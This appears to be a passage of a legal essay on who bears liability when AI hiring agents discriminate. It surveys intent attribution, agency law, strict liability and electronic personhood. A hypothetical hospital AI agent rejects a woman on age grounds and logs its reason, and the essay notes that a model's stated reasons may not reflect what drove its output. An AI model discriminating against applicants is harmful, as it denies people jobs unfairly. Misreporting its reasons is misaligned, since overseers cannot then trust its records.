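Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI programs do not have intentions as people do. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that if courts still required an actual intention, companies could avoid liability by replacing people with software. It proposes that the law either attribute an intention to the program or judge its conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the program would be responsible.

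In hiring, Ayres and Balkin's approach would matter most for disparate treatment claims. Suppose a hospital's AI agent logs that it rejected a woman because she "will probably retire soon". If a recruiter had written that, the note would be strong evidence of intentional age discrimination, but here nobody at the hospital, the vendor or the model developer had that thought. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, a court could treat the agent's rejection as it would treat the recruiter's. The same reasoning would affect damages under Title VII, because Congress allowed compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact.

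Deciding what counts as the objective equivalent of intent is difficult. If a disparity were enough, disparate treatment would be the same as disparate impact, except with higher damages. A log that mentions age is better evidence, but a language model's stated reasons do not always match what produced its output. Objective standards also do not determine which of the three companies should pay.

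The published version of *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency law to diagnose problems with AI agents, but does not treat the software as a legal agent. A principal typically knows less than its agent, has to leave it some discretion, and worries about its loyalty. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may fail for AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. The hospital, for example, cannot motivate its AI agent with a bonus, and one recruiter would need more than three working weeks to listen to every interview. The analysis supports requiring searchable records, but records alone do not compensate a rejected applicant.

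### Strict liability and legal personhood

Other scholars would make users strictly liable, even without proof of carelessness. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) compares this to employers' liability for torts their employees commit at work. A person harmed by an AI agent would not have to discover why it went wrong, and the company that profits from the agent would have a reason to supervise it.

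One objection is that an employer is liable under the doctrine only if an employee commits a tort, which usually requires carelessness, and it is unclear what carelessness means for a program. Another is that strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents that make fewer mistakes than people do. For disparate impact, the proposal would change less than it seems to, because applicants already do not have to prove carelessness or intent. Strict liability would go further only if it removed the employer's chance to justify a criterion, and then even requiring a license that the job needs could become unlawful.

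A more radical proposal is to make AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year, and the Commission did not adopt the idea. Supporters can point out that corporations are legal persons despite having no minds.

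But a corporation has assets and is run by people. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that companies could use artificial legal persons to shield themselves from liability. If the hospital's AI agent were a legal person with no money, an applicant could win a judgment against it and collect nothing, while the hospital and the vendor blamed the agent for the pause rule. Lawmakers could require insurance or a compensation fund, but they would still have to decide which company must pay for it.
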